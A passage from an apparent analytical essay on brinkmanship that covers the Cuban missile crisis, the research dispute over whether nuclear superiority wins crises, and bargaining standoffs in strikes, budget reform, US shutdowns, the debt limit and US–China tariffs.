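Khrushchev may also have been responding to the ordinary threat of a deliberate invasion. The United States was visibly preparing to attack Cuba, where its conventional forces were much stronger than his. That prospect would have been a reason to withdraw even if nobody had feared an accident. But both sides feared an invasion largely because it might lead to nuclear war, so the two fears are hard to separate in the records.

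### Two frightened leaders

Another reading is that both leaders scared themselves. In Blanton's account, they drew back because each sensed that events were getting out of control. Radchenko and Zubok describe Khrushchev as eager for a deal by the end of 27 October. He was worried about the two U-2 incidents and about a message from the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, asking him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev later wondered aloud whether the request was temporary madness or "the absence of brains".

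The brief notes of the Presidium's meeting on 28 October are consistent with this. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) begins with an order to retaliate if the Americans attacked, followed by the agreement to dismantle the missiles. The archive's editors think Khrushchev probably believed that the crisis was about to be resolved or to spin out of control. Robert Kennedy also seemed frightened, though he may have been acting. Dobrynin reported that he had never seen Kennedy so upset, and that Kennedy kept repeating that there was very little time.

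The accidents of 27 October may explain why Khrushchev stopped bargaining so suddenly, but not why he was prepared to retreat. On 22 October the Presidium had resolved to avoid war, and by 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles, before either U-2 incident. On 27 October Khrushchev still felt safe enough to demand more in return.

Not everyone involved was equally afraid, either. In his report on the U-2, Malinovsky treated shooting it down as a routine measure, and the Soviet officers in Cuba saw it the same way. The people responsible for an accident that alarms a head of government can believe they did their job well.

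This reading also overlaps with Schelling's theory, since Khrushchev apparently did yield out of fear of a disaster that neither side would choose. The two differ over Kennedy, who in this reading did not calmly set the level of danger. He seems to have been as worried as Khrushchev, and he offered concessions of his own.

### The concealed bargain

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing the missiles from Turkey within four or five months, provided the promise stayed secret. He said a public deal would seriously divide NATO. Only two or three other people in Washington knew about the offer. Dixit and colleagues describe the American message as demanding an answer within 12 to 24 hours and warning of "drastic consequences" otherwise. According to Dobrynin's cable, Kennedy asked for a reply the next day, but as "a request, and not an ultimatum".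 Dobrynin may have softened the message, or the Americans may have remembered it as tougher than it was.

The secrecy helped create the legend that Kennedy had simply outlasted Khrushchev. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes how Kennedy hid the truth about the settlement and sacrificed his ambassador to the United Nations, Adlai Stevenson, who had accused Dulles of brinkmanship in 1956.

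Radchenko and Zubok cite cables from Moscow that show how much Khrushchev valued the promise on Turkey. They think he told Dobrynin to get the word "agreement" from Robert Kennedy so that Khrushchev could present his colleagues with an exchange instead of a surrender. In the notation used earlier, the promise reduced L. If it cut L from 1 to 0.5, with W at 1 and C at 10, Khrushchev's critical risk would fall from 18% to 14%, so he would yield at a lower level of danger.

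But Dixit and colleagues report that Khrushchev decided to back down before he received Kennedy's message through Dobrynin, which only reinforced his decision. The missiles in Turkey were obsolete, and Washington already wanted to replace them with a submarine in the Mediterranean. Because the deal to remove them was secret, Khrushchev could not use it to defend his reputation. When the Presidium dismissed him two years later, the Cuban adventure was one of the main charges against him.

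The most plausible account combines the three readings. Fear of war had brought the Presidium close to a settlement by 25 October, and the growing danger of 27 October probably persuaded Khrushchev to stop looking for better terms. The offer on Turkey made his retreat easier but probably did not cause it. Kennedy benefited from a danger he had not controlled, and he was also willing to make concessions to end it.

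### Rival games

In a survey of game-theoretic explanations, Zagare (2014) argues that the bargain refutes Schelling's reading of the crisis as a contest in risk-taking. In Powell's formal version of Schelling's theory, a crisis can end only in victory for one side or in disaster, but most historians now regard the settlement as a compromise.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because governments can also use risk to bargain over terms. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, while Kennedy agreed to remove some old missiles in Turkey and promised not to invade Cuba. A model with only winners and losers leaves out that bargain, but fear of disaster may still have affected it.

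Chicken cannot easily explain a compromise, because each side would do better to defy an opponent who was going to yield. Nigel Howard tried to solve this problem by letting each side choose a policy that depends on the other's policy. In one stable outcome, the Soviet Union withdraws its missiles only if the United States does not attack, and the United States refrains from attacking only if it expects the Soviet Union to follow that policy.

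John Harsanyi objected that this requires a threat that is not credible. If the Soviet Union were determined to keep the missiles whatever happened, attacking would bring war, so a rational American government would not attack. Knowing this, the Soviet Union should keep the missiles. The territory example has the same problem.

Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel compared twelve possible combinations of moves, including an air strike, a blockade and a Soviet withdrawal. They could explain why Washington chose a blockade and why Moscow responded by withdrawing. But their model assumes that the players look ahead only one move and one reply, so it cannot explain why the United States then lifted the blockade.

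Steven Brams argues in the mathematics magazine Plus that chicken does not represent the two leaders' preferences well. His "theory of moves" starts from an existing situation and lets each side think through a longer series of moves and replies. In this theory, the compromise is stable because either side would expect any departure from it to lead back to it. Zagare objects that Brams begins with the quarantine and so cannot explain why Khrushchev sent the missiles.

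Zagare's own model covers the whole crisis. Khrushchev sends the missiles because he expects no forceful response. Kennedy responds with a blockade because he thinks an attack would probably lead to war. Khrushchev learns from the blockade that Kennedy cares more than he had supposed, and they compromise. The model fits the Soviet expectation of presenting Kennedy with an accomplished fact, and it does not require Kennedy to have manipulated anything. The risk of war is still essential to the model, because without that risk Kennedy would have had much less reason to prefer a blockade to an air strike.

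## Nuclear superiority or resolve: what decides crises?

In October 1962 the United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023), and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Political scientists disagree about whether the American lead influenced his decision. If larger arsenals win crises, governments have a reason to build them. In 2023 a commission set up by the US Congress called for a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both. Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue against such a build-up in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*.

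### How a larger arsenal could raise resolve

People who think nuclear superiority is useless usually start from the premise that nuclear weapons have made victory between nuclear powers impossible. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) describes this premise as the basis of the theory of the nuclear revolution. Robert Jervis argued in 1984 that superiority gives little leverage to a side that still cannot protect its own civilisation (Arms Control Wonk, 2018). Preble and Ruiz argue that a government needs enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, and that any more bring only "the illusion of leverage".

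On this view, in the notation used earlier, C is about the same for both sides however many warheads each has, so the critical risk, (W + L)/(W + C), depends only on the stakes. If C is 1,000 for both, a side whose W and L are each 3 has a critical risk of 0.6%, compared with 0.2% for a side whose W and L are each 1.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig agrees that nuclear crises are contests in risk-taking, but denies that C is the same for both sides. He argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that a state with a superior arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one. Superiority therefore works by raising resolve. It might lower a state's own C by letting it destroy enemy weapons before they are launched, or raise the opponent's C by threatening more damage.

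The table shows what happens if superiority halves a state's C, with W and L both at 1.

| C without superiority | C with superiority | Critical risk without | Critical risk with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.004% |

Superiority adds 15 percentage points to the risk a state will accept when C is 10, but almost nothing when C is 100,000. It still doubles the critical risk, so in principle a government willing to accept a 0.004% risk could outlast one that would stop at 0.002%. But no government can tell these risks apart, and a single nuclear alert might carry a greater risk than either.

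An opponent with more at stake can also cancel the advantage. Doubling both W and L has the same effect on the critical risk as halving C. Halving C is a generous assumption, because destroying half of an enemy's missiles would do little good if the other half could still reach every large city. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's 2018 book, the strategist Charles Glaser objected that Kroenig's counts of warheads, ruined cities and deaths do not rebut the traditional case against superiority.

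Preble and Ruiz also accuse Kroenig of contradicting himself, because he attributes the advantage of nuclear superiority to attacks on enemy weapons but measures it in deaths. This objection fails because a missile destroyed in its silo kills nobody in the country it was aimed at.

### Two studies with different answers

Kroenig tested his theory on the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data, a catalogue of crises that records whether each participant achieved its goals. It contains 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 2001, involving 26 pairs of opponents. He entered each pair twice, once for each side, which gave him 52 cases. He counted a victory as success, and a compromise, stalemate or defeat as failure. In the main analysis, he treated the state with more warheads as superior. His statistical model controlled for conventional military strength, the stakes and whether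 a state could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Kroenig found that states with nuclear superiority achieved their goals 53% of the time and inferior states 15%, although he had expected superiority not to matter. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely to succeed. The raw percentages give a ratio of only about three and a half, so the larger figure presumably comes from the statistical adjustments.

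In the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann reported on more than 200 compellent threats, which demand a change to the status quo. Nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with more than 30% for non-nuclear states. Preble and Ruiz cite similar figures from Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book: 16% for states with a nuclear monopoly and 33% for non-nuclear states.

Sechser and Fuhrmann gave two reasons why nuclear weapons might not help a state make compellent threats. The weapons are of little use for seizing something valuable, such as territory, because they may ruin it. And a state making a compellent threat wants something it has so far lived without, so the prize is rarely worth the international backlash that a nuclear attack would cause. Pakistan, for example, badly wants all of Kashmir but has survived for decades without it.

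The two studies address different questions. Many of the failed threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann mention were American demands on countries without nuclear weapons, such as Panama in 1989 and Serbia in 1999, so these disputes were not contests in which both sides risked nuclear attack. The low success rate of such demands is good evidence against the idea that a nuclear arsenal makes every demand more persuasive, but much weaker evidence about crises between two nuclear powers.

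### The argument over the data

In March 2013 the two sides debated their findings on a political science blog, the Duck of Minerva. Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that, by the ICB's judgements, the superior side had won only 10 of the 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. Kroenig (2013) replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* that this was misleading because many crises have no winner.

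Kroenig was right. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's own list, the superior side failed to win ten crises, but eight of those had no winner. The inferior side alone won only two, over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and in Angola in 1975. Leaving out the Suez crisis of 1956, in which both superpowers count as winners, only one side won in 11 crises, and the superior side won nine of them. If each had been a coin flip, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 6.5% of the time.

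Counting each pair twice was a more serious problem. *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) compares it to an exit poll that lists every voter twice, once as voting for one candidate and once as voting against the other. The American victory and the Soviet defeat in the Cuban missile crisis are the same event. Kroenig replied that researchers normally count each participant separately because both sides can win or lose. This is defensible if the statistics treat the two entries as linked. Kroenig's method was meant to do this, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found an error in the variable that linked them.

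They also disagreed about how to count allies' arsenals. In the Berlin Wall crisis, the Soviet Union prevailed against an alliance that included the United States, which had far more warheads. But Kroenig compared the Soviet arsenal separately with those of Britain and France, which produced four entries in which superiority seemed to work. When Sechser and Fuhrmann counted allied arsenals together, the effect of superiority disappeared. Kroenig answered that allies do not always act together, as when Washington pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Suez. He said his result held when he excluded states with a nuclear-armed protector.

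**Deterrence and compellence.** Some of the crises Kroenig coded as victories involved no successful demand. In 1995–96 China held military exercises near Taiwan, the United States sent an aircraft carrier, and China did not attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann called this deterrence at most, not compellence. In the Congo in 1964, American aircraft helped Belgian paratroopers rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union objected but conceded nothing. Kroenig replied that the distinction is hard to draw even for the Cuban missile crisis, since it depends on whether the status quo was the situation before or after the missiles arrived. Brinkmanship can serve either purpose, so a test of it should include deterrence cases, but not the Congo case, in which neither superpower was trying to make the other yield.

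Kroenig (2013) mainly objected that almost nothing in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study predicted whether threats succeeded. In its published table, only a show of force during the crisis had a statistically significant effect. The two sides' nuclear weapons, the conventional balance and the stakes did not. Some results in the appendix even suggested that weaker states made more successful threats, which he took as a sign of faulty data. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that surprising results are not a reason to discard data, and that conventional strength and stakes were poor predictors in Kroenig's study too. They added that weak states often resist strong ones to protect their reputations. As Kroenig said, this explains why strong states' threats fail, but not why weak states' threats would succeed more often.

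One possible answer, suggested by a reader of the blog, is that weak states make threats only when the odds favour them. Kroenig said that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own checks had ruled this out. Such checks are hard to make conclusive, because nobody has a full list of the threats that governments considered but did not make.

### Checking Kroenig's result

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reran Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* (2013). The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if superiority made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. In Kroenig's version it was 0.003. Correcting the linking error, which had sorted the entries into 17 groups instead of 26, raised it to 0.039. With a method better suited to so few cases, it was 0.072.

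These corrections did not change Kroenig's judgements about who had won or which side was superior, but many of those are also disputable.

| Crisis | One judgement | Made by | Another judgement | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950 | Stalemate | Kroenig | Soviet victory | Higgins and colleagues |
| Berlin Wall, 1961 | Soviet victory | ICB | Soviet failure | *Threading the Needle* |
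| Sino-Soviet border conflict, 1969 | Soviet victory | Kroenig | Stalemate | ICB |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | American victory | ICB | Stalemate | Higgins and colleagues |
| Attack on the Indian parliament, 2001 | Indian victory | ICB | Indian failure | *Threading the Needle* |

Higgins and colleagues would also drop the Congo crisis and treat neither India nor Pakistan as superior in 1999 or 2001, because estimates of their arsenals overlap. With all their changes, the superior side's record in the simple count above falls from nine wins out of 11 to five out of eight. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 73% of the time.

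Accepting only some of these changes is enough to weaken the result. To reflect uncertainty about each disputed judgement, Higgins and colleagues repeated the analysis many times, choosing at random between Kroenig's version and their own. Even when each of their corrections had only a 5% chance of being used, the effect of superiority was no longer statistically significant at the looser threshold of 0.10.

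They also found that the state with more warheads had the stronger conventional forces in all but two of the pairings. The exceptions were the American–Soviet disputes over Angola and Afghanistan. The data therefore contain almost no cases that could show whether winners owed their success to nuclear or conventional superiority. Better judgements about individual crises would not solve this problem. A statistical model can still produce an answer, but the answer depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

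However, states whose nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate were more likely to win in most versions of the analysis. This fits the theory of critical risk, because an opponent that could destroy a state's whole arsenal in a first strike would have a low C and could accept more risk. But Higgins and colleagues call the finding tentative because it comes from the same 26 pairs of opponents.

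### Disputes that never become crises

*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (Fanlo and Sukin 2023) found that a very large nuclear advantage helps a state less in a crisis than a small one. The study used ICB data up to 2010 and varied how large a lead counted as superiority. When a single extra warhead was enough, superiority was associated with winning, as in Kroenig's study. The association disappeared when the analysis included only crises in which one side had at least twice as many weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment's account of the research, when one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred the stronger one 82% of the time. Higher thresholds leave fewer crises to study, so the results for the largest advantages rest on the fewest cases.

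Fanlo and Sukin explain the pattern as a selection effect. A government with a far smaller arsenal usually gives in before a dispute becomes a crisis. It resists only if backing down would also threaten its survival, and then it is willing to run a very high risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose a strong state makes 100 demands of weaker ones. In 90 cases the weaker state gives in at once, and nobody records a crisis. In the other ten, the weaker state resists because its survival is at stake, and it prevails in eight. The strong state gets its way in 92% of the disputes but only 20% of the recorded crises. Superiority may therefore be most useful in disputes that never enter the data. If so, the success rate in recorded crises, whether low or high, does not show how useful superiority is.

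### What leaders believe about the balance

In Kroenig's theory, crisis outcomes depend on how much each leader expects to lose, and warhead counts may be a poor guide to that. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, found that governments judge the nuclear balance by many features of their forces and often have wrong or incomplete information about the other side's. When Logan repeated two prominent statistical studies with new data, the results depended on how he measured the balance. American and Soviet records from the Cold War also showed that leaders interpreted the same balance inconsistently and subjectively.

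In 1962, American nuclear superiority reassured Ellsberg's superiors, but Kennedy saw a much greater danger of war than they did. In a 1963 speech that Preble and Ruiz quote, he said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that leave an opponent to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". This is some evidence that superiority did not make Kennedy feel safe, but it cannot show that Soviet inferiority had no effect on Khrushchev, who had to decide whether to withdraw.

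Comparing crises in which the nuclear balance stayed the same avoids some of these problems. *Threading the Needle* compares two confrontations between India and Pakistan. In 1999, during the Kargil War, India recaptured mountain posts on its side of the dividing line in Kashmir, and Pakistan withdrew. In 2001–02, India mobilised its army after an attack on its parliament but did not get what it demanded. The nuclear balance and the importance of Kashmir to both countries had hardly changed. The paper argues that the outcomes differed because in 1999 India had a limited military option that could succeed without much risk of escalation, and in 2001–02 it did not. It still accepts that superiority can play a limited role when a state is weak in conventional forces but has a very large nuclear lead, as the United States did in Berlin.

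### What twenty crises can show

These studies do not show that superiority has no effect, because a statistically insignificant result may come from too little data. Higgins and colleagues found that some of their estimates were compatible with both almost no effect and an increase of more than 80% in the probability of victory. That range is too wide to support either side's stronger claims.

More cases will not settle the question soon. If the superior side wins 60% of crises in which only one side prevails, researchers would need about 190 such crises to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage at the usual significance threshold. The ICB data contain 11 from just over half a century, so at that rate it would take nearly a thousand years to collect enough.

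The theory that the more resolved side wins is no easier to test. Critical risk depends on how leaders value the possible outcomes, and nobody can observe that directly. If researchers infer resolve from who won, no case can contradict the theory. They can estimate resolve from the apparent stakes instead, but Kroenig found only some support for stakes mattering, and Sechser and Fuhrmann found no significant effect.

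Even if superiority wins crises, it does not follow that a country should seek it. A government whose critical risk rises from 18% to 33% may win more often partly because it accepts more danger. Using a formal model, Debs (2026) found in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* that greater nuclear capabilities clearly improve security only in narrow circumstances. Capabilities that make striking first more attractive may bring better peace terms, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

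## Brinkmanship in budgets, strikes and trade

Strikes, budget disputes and tariff wars are much more common than nuclear crises, so researchers have more cases to study. People often call such disputes brinkmanship, but the pressure to settle can come from different sources.

| Source of pressure | What happens while neither side yields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An accumulating cost | Both sides lose a little more every day | A strike or a government shutdown |
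| A deadline with a known penalty | Little changes until the date, and then a predictable loss follows | A tariff due to start on an announced day |
| An uncontrolled breakdown | Each day brings some chance of a disaster that neither side would choose | A government about to run out of cash |

A dispute is brinkmanship in Schelling's sense only if it carries a chance of breakdown that the parties don't control. If losses simply accumulate until one side gives in, it is a war of attrition. A known deadline gives both sides a reason to wait until the last moment, when they face something close to the single-move game of chicken. Many real disputes combine attrition with a risk of breakdown. In a strike, for example, the main losses are wages and output, but a long strike might also bankrupt the firm.

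### Strikes

Strikes are hard to explain because both sides lose by them and would do better to agree at the start on the wage they eventually accept. Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared three kinds of explanation with data from the United States and Canada. One kind treats a strike as a war of attrition, and the other two rely on private information. In screening models, the union does not know how profitable the firm is, so it makes a demand that only a profitable firm would accept. In signalling models, the firm holds out to prove that it cannot pay more.

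An example with invented numbers shows how screening works. A firm and its union are negotiating a contract for the next 100 weeks. The firm can afford to pay a bonus of up to $10 an hour if it is profitable and up to $4 if it is not, and the union thinks the two are equally likely. The union could ask for $4 and get it at once. Suppose it asks for $5.20 instead and, if the firm refuses, strikes for 20 weeks before settling for $4:

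- A profitable firm that accepts keeps $4.80 an hour for 100 weeks. If it refuses, it keeps $6 an hour for 80 weeks, which comes to the same total, so any slightly lower demand would persuade it to accept.
- An unprofitable firm has to refuse, and the strike follows.
- The union averages $4.20 an hour over the whole period, compared with $4 for the safe demand.

The union must be willing to strike to find out what the firm can pay. The weak point in this theory is the assumption that the strike lasts 20 weeks. Once the firm has refused, the union knows that the firm is unprofitable and would rather settle for $4 the next day. But if a profitable firm expects that, it will refuse too. The theory therefore works only if something stops the union from lowering its demand quickly.

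Screening models predict lower wages after longer strikes, because the firms that hold out are those that cannot afford higher wages. In the simplest war of attrition, an observer cannot predict the winner from the length of the contest. That model also does not easily explain why most contract negotiations end without a strike, since in its symmetric equilibrium neither side concedes at the start.

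The evidence that private information causes strikes is mixed. Tracy (1986), in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, found some support for it in major American contract negotiations from 1973 to 1977. Strikes also tend to last longer in business downturns, when firms have less to lose by closing. But wages do not reliably fall as strikes get longer, which counts against the simple screening model. Early models also assumed that a union without a contract had to strike, but American workers can often stay at work under the expired terms and put pressure on the firm in other ways. Studies that count only strikes therefore miss many disputes.

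Chun and Schaller show that a strike can also occur because it changes the union's bargaining position in later years, and that such strikes become more likely the more the two sides care about the future. Solidarity, reputation and politics within the union can cause strikes too. In any of these cases, the side that concedes on wages may still have gained something from the strike.

### Delayed budget reform

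Governments sometimes let deficits and inflation grow for years after everyone agrees they must end. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain this delay as a war of attrition over who will pay. They reject the idea that countries simply wait until conditions get very bad, because people can see the deterioration coming.

In their model, a government loses tax revenue and starts to run a deficit. It covers a share *m* of the deficit by a harmful method such as printing money, and borrows the rest at an interest rate *i*. Two groups could end the deficit by agreeing to higher ordinary taxes. The group that concedes pays a share *s* of these taxes, more than half, and the other group pays the rest. Until one concedes, each unit of revenue from inflation does extra damage *d* to a group, and only that group knows its own *d*.

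A group decides how long to hold out by comparing two amounts, both measured as multiples of the yearly tax bill that would end the deficit:

1. If the other group concedes, the group that waited saves (2*s* − 1) a year for ever, which is worth (2*s* − 1)/*i* today.
2. Waiting costs *m*(*d* + ½ − *s*) a year. The group suffers from inflation and pays half of the revenue it raises, but puts off its larger share of the ordinary taxes.
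3. If *k* is the rate per year at which the other group concedes, the best moment to give in is when *k*(2*s* − 1)/*i* = *m*(*d* + ½ − *s*).

The groups that inflation hurts most concede first. As time passes without a concession, each side learns that the other is not one of the groups hurt most, so its hope of an early victory fades. The size of the debt does not affect the decision to concede, because a larger debt raises the gain from winning and the losses from waiting in the same proportion.

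The table shows the average delay when the interest rate is 10%, the government covers half the deficit through inflation, and *d* is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.25 and 2.25.

| Share of new taxes paid by the group that concedes | Average delay before reform |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 60% | 1.1 years |
| 75% | 3.1 years |
| 90% | 5.4 years |

An unequal division of the burden gives each group more reason to wait, while faster inflation gives them less. If the government covered three-quarters of the deficit through inflation instead of half, the average delay in the 75% case would fall from 3.1 years to about two. Linking wages to prices makes inflation easier to live with, so it can postpone reform. The delay also depends on private information, because if everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would concede immediately.

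Alesina and Drazen cite several cases in which a government adopted a programme much like one that had failed earlier. Raymond Poincaré's successful French reform of 1926 resembled his plan of 1924, and the burden fell mainly on the working class. In Germany, reform came in November 1923, after a new law had let the government act by decree. Israel's plan of July 1985 placed a heavier burden on workers than earlier attempts had, so there, as in France, it was mostly labour that gave way.

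The best rival explanation is that the losers were outvoted rather than worn down. The right had consolidated its power in France by 1926. The theory is hard to test because Alesina and Drazen treat a decisive election or a grant of emergency powers as a form of concession. In *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006), Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi found in a large sample of countries that reform was more likely during a crisis, under a new government, and when the government was strong or faced few constraints. The finding about crises fits a contest that ends when waiting becomes too painful. The other findings fit that theory too, but we would also expect them if governments reform whenever they have the votes.

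### Shutdowns

An American government shutdown is also mainly a war of attrition. When Congress does not pass a funding law, many federal employees have to stay at home, and others work without pay. Nobody knows how long this will last, but the damage builds up fairly predictably. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) expected the effects of the 2025 shutdown to be mostly temporary but to intensify as it went on.

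That shutdown lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025, breaking the 35-day record set in 2018–19. Republicans wanted a temporary funding bill without conditions. The Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee (2025) accused Democrats of demanding $1.5 trillion in new spending, while Democrats emphasised health insurance subsidies that were about to expire. The Democrats gave way first, when eight members of their Senate caucus voted for a funding bill that did not extend the subsidies, in return for a promise of a later vote on them.

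According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026), at least 670,000 employees were sent home at some point and about 730,000 worked without pay. All of them later received their wages. The CBO estimated that the shutdown permanently reduced output by about $11 billion, a small amount for the American economy. The S&P 500 share index rose during the shutdown, which gives little sign that investors feared a catastrophe.

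Growing disruption to air travel and food assistance probably pushed both parties towards a settlement. This fits the attrition theory, but the votes offer a simpler explanation, because a few senators could end the shutdown whatever the rest of their party preferred. Back pay may also have prolonged the shutdown, because it protected workers from a lasting loss and so reduced the pressure on politicians to settle. Linking wages to prices has a similar effect in Alesina and Drazen's model.

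According to *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown* (Pringle, 2026), Congress faces another deadline on 11 December 2026, when funding expires. Four senators have said they will oppose any short-term deal that does not restrict spending on the war with Iran.

### The debt limit

The debt limit is a legal cap on federal borrowing. It does not control spending, which Congress approves separately, so the Treasury can reach the cap while it still has bills to pay. It can then run down its cash and use accounting measures to gain time. The X-date is the day when it can no longer pay all its bills on time. Missing a payment on the national debt would be a default, which could devastate the world's financial system.

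The X-date is uncertain because it depends on tax receipts and daily spending. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027* that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, expects the government to reach its $41.1 trillion limit in February or March 2027 and the next X-date to fall in October. Ma (2026) reports in *The U.S. will hit its debt limit sooner than expected* that Bank of America thinks the X-date could fall uncomfortably close to Congress's summer recess.

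Suppose the Treasury is equally likely to run out of cash on any of 14 days. If everyone knew the date, Congress could safely wait until the day before. Since nobody does, waiting until the end of the fifth day carries a 36% risk of default. If the cash has lasted until then, the chance of running out on a given day rises from 7% on the first day to 14% on the eighth and 100% on the last. This example exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the Treasury can watch its balance and warn Congress as the date approaches. But lawmakers can misjudge how long it takes to find the votes, and investors may panic before the money runs out.

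The best measurements of this danger come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Debt Limit* (2026) compares the yields, or returns that investors demand, on Treasury bills that mature just before and just after the projected X-date. The yields are normally almost identical, but those on the later bills rise when investors fear a default.

| Standoff | Period of acute market concern | What happened in the markets | Who gave way |
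|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6 July to 2 August | Yields on the bills most at risk rose to over three times the main short-term interest rate | Democrats accepted spending limits without the tax increases they wanted |
| 2013 | 24 September to 17 October | These yields rose to over five times that rate | Republicans dropped nearly all their demands over the health care law |
| 2023 | 5 April to 3 June | Dealers would trade some bills only after lining up a buyer | President Joe Biden dropped his refusal to negotiate and accepted spending caps, while Republicans settled for smaller cuts |

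The Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimates that fear of default during eight debt-limit standoffs between 2011 and 2023 added $107–161 million to the government's first-year borrowing costs. GAO had earlier put the cost of the 2011 standoff alone at about $1.3 billion. The newer figure counts only securities issued during periods of acute concern, and GAO says its method may understate the effect. Neither figure includes lasting damage to confidence. After the 2011 standoff, the ratings agency Standard and Poor's lowered its rating of US government debt from AAA to AA+, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Debt Limit Brinkmanship Threatens Markets*.

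The 2025 shutdown cost far more than GAO's newer estimate for all eight standoffs combined, even though a default would be much worse than a shutdown. This is typical of brinkmanship, where most of the harm is a risk that may never materialise. The yields also do not show how large the risk was, because the chance of default they imply depends on how much investors expected to lose. An extra percentage point of annual yield on a one-month bill is worth about 8 cents per $100. If investors expected a default to cost them $1 per $100, that would imply an 8% chance of default, but if they expected to lose only 10 cents through a short delay, it would imply about 80%.

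The standoffs fit Schelling's theory fairly well, since both parties faced a disaster that neither wanted and whose timing neither could predict exactly. But market fear does not explain which party yielded. Fear was greatest, relative to the prevailing interest rate, in 2013, when Republicans gave way, but Democrats made the main concessions in 2011. The best rival explanation is ordinary political strength. A party that controls the House of Representatives can demand spending cuts in any budget negotiation, so some of the spending limits adopted in 2011 and 2023 might have passed without a threat of default.

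### Tariffs

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced new tariffs on imports from dozens of countries. Share prices fell sharply, and by 8 April the S&P 500 was 19% below its February peak. The prices of American government bonds then fell too, although frightened investors usually buy them. According to The Daily Upside, the yield on ten-year bonds rose from 4.1–4.2% on 2 April to as much as 4.5% on 9 April. That day Trump paused the country-by-country tariffs on most countries for 90 days, but not those on China.

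The economist Stein (2025) had little doubt that worries about the bond market drove the decision to pause. Hoffman (2025), in *The lesson from Trump’s backtrack*, noted that Trump did not change course when shares lost about $10 trillion in value, but did after the sharpest moves in government bonds since 2008. Trump said that people "were getting a little bit yippy, a little bit afraid". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the main rival account, saying that the pause had been the strategy all along. The timing and Trump's own remarks make that hard to believe as a full explanation.

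The alarm was an uncontrolled risk in Schelling's sense. Trump could set the tariffs but could not control how investors reacted, and a financial crisis would have hurt both the United States and its trading partners. But there is no sign that he created this danger on purpose, and it put pressure on him instead of the other countries. In Schelling's example, one person rocks a rowing boat to frighten the other into rowing. Trump was the one rocking the boat, but he became frightened and stopped before most of the other countries had made any firm concession.

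Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125%. At those rates much of the trade between the two countries was no longer profitable, so both economies faced a large and fairly certain cost. In Geneva on 12 May the two governments agreed to cut the American tariffs to 30% and the Chinese tariffs to 10% for 90 days. Both retreated at the same time, so it is hard to say that either yielded first.

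In October 2025 China announced wider controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November, so both the deadline and the penalty were known. The two sides settled on 30 October at a meeting in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the new controls, and Trump dropped the threatened tariff and reduced an existing one. China's control over rare earths probably explains the settlement better than financial panic does. China could cut off supplies and bear the loss, so its threat did not have to leave anything to chance.

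Since then the two governments have mostly postponed their deadlines. The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but they extended it to 10 January 2027. gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) reports that China kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended and left a 10% tariff in place. Both sides have proposed tariff cuts covering $60 billion of trade but have not completed the plan. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

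Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from three summits that year, while Xi's position improved. Their judgement is about the whole relationship, so it does not show that China won a contest of risk-taking.

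### How these disputes differ from nuclear crises

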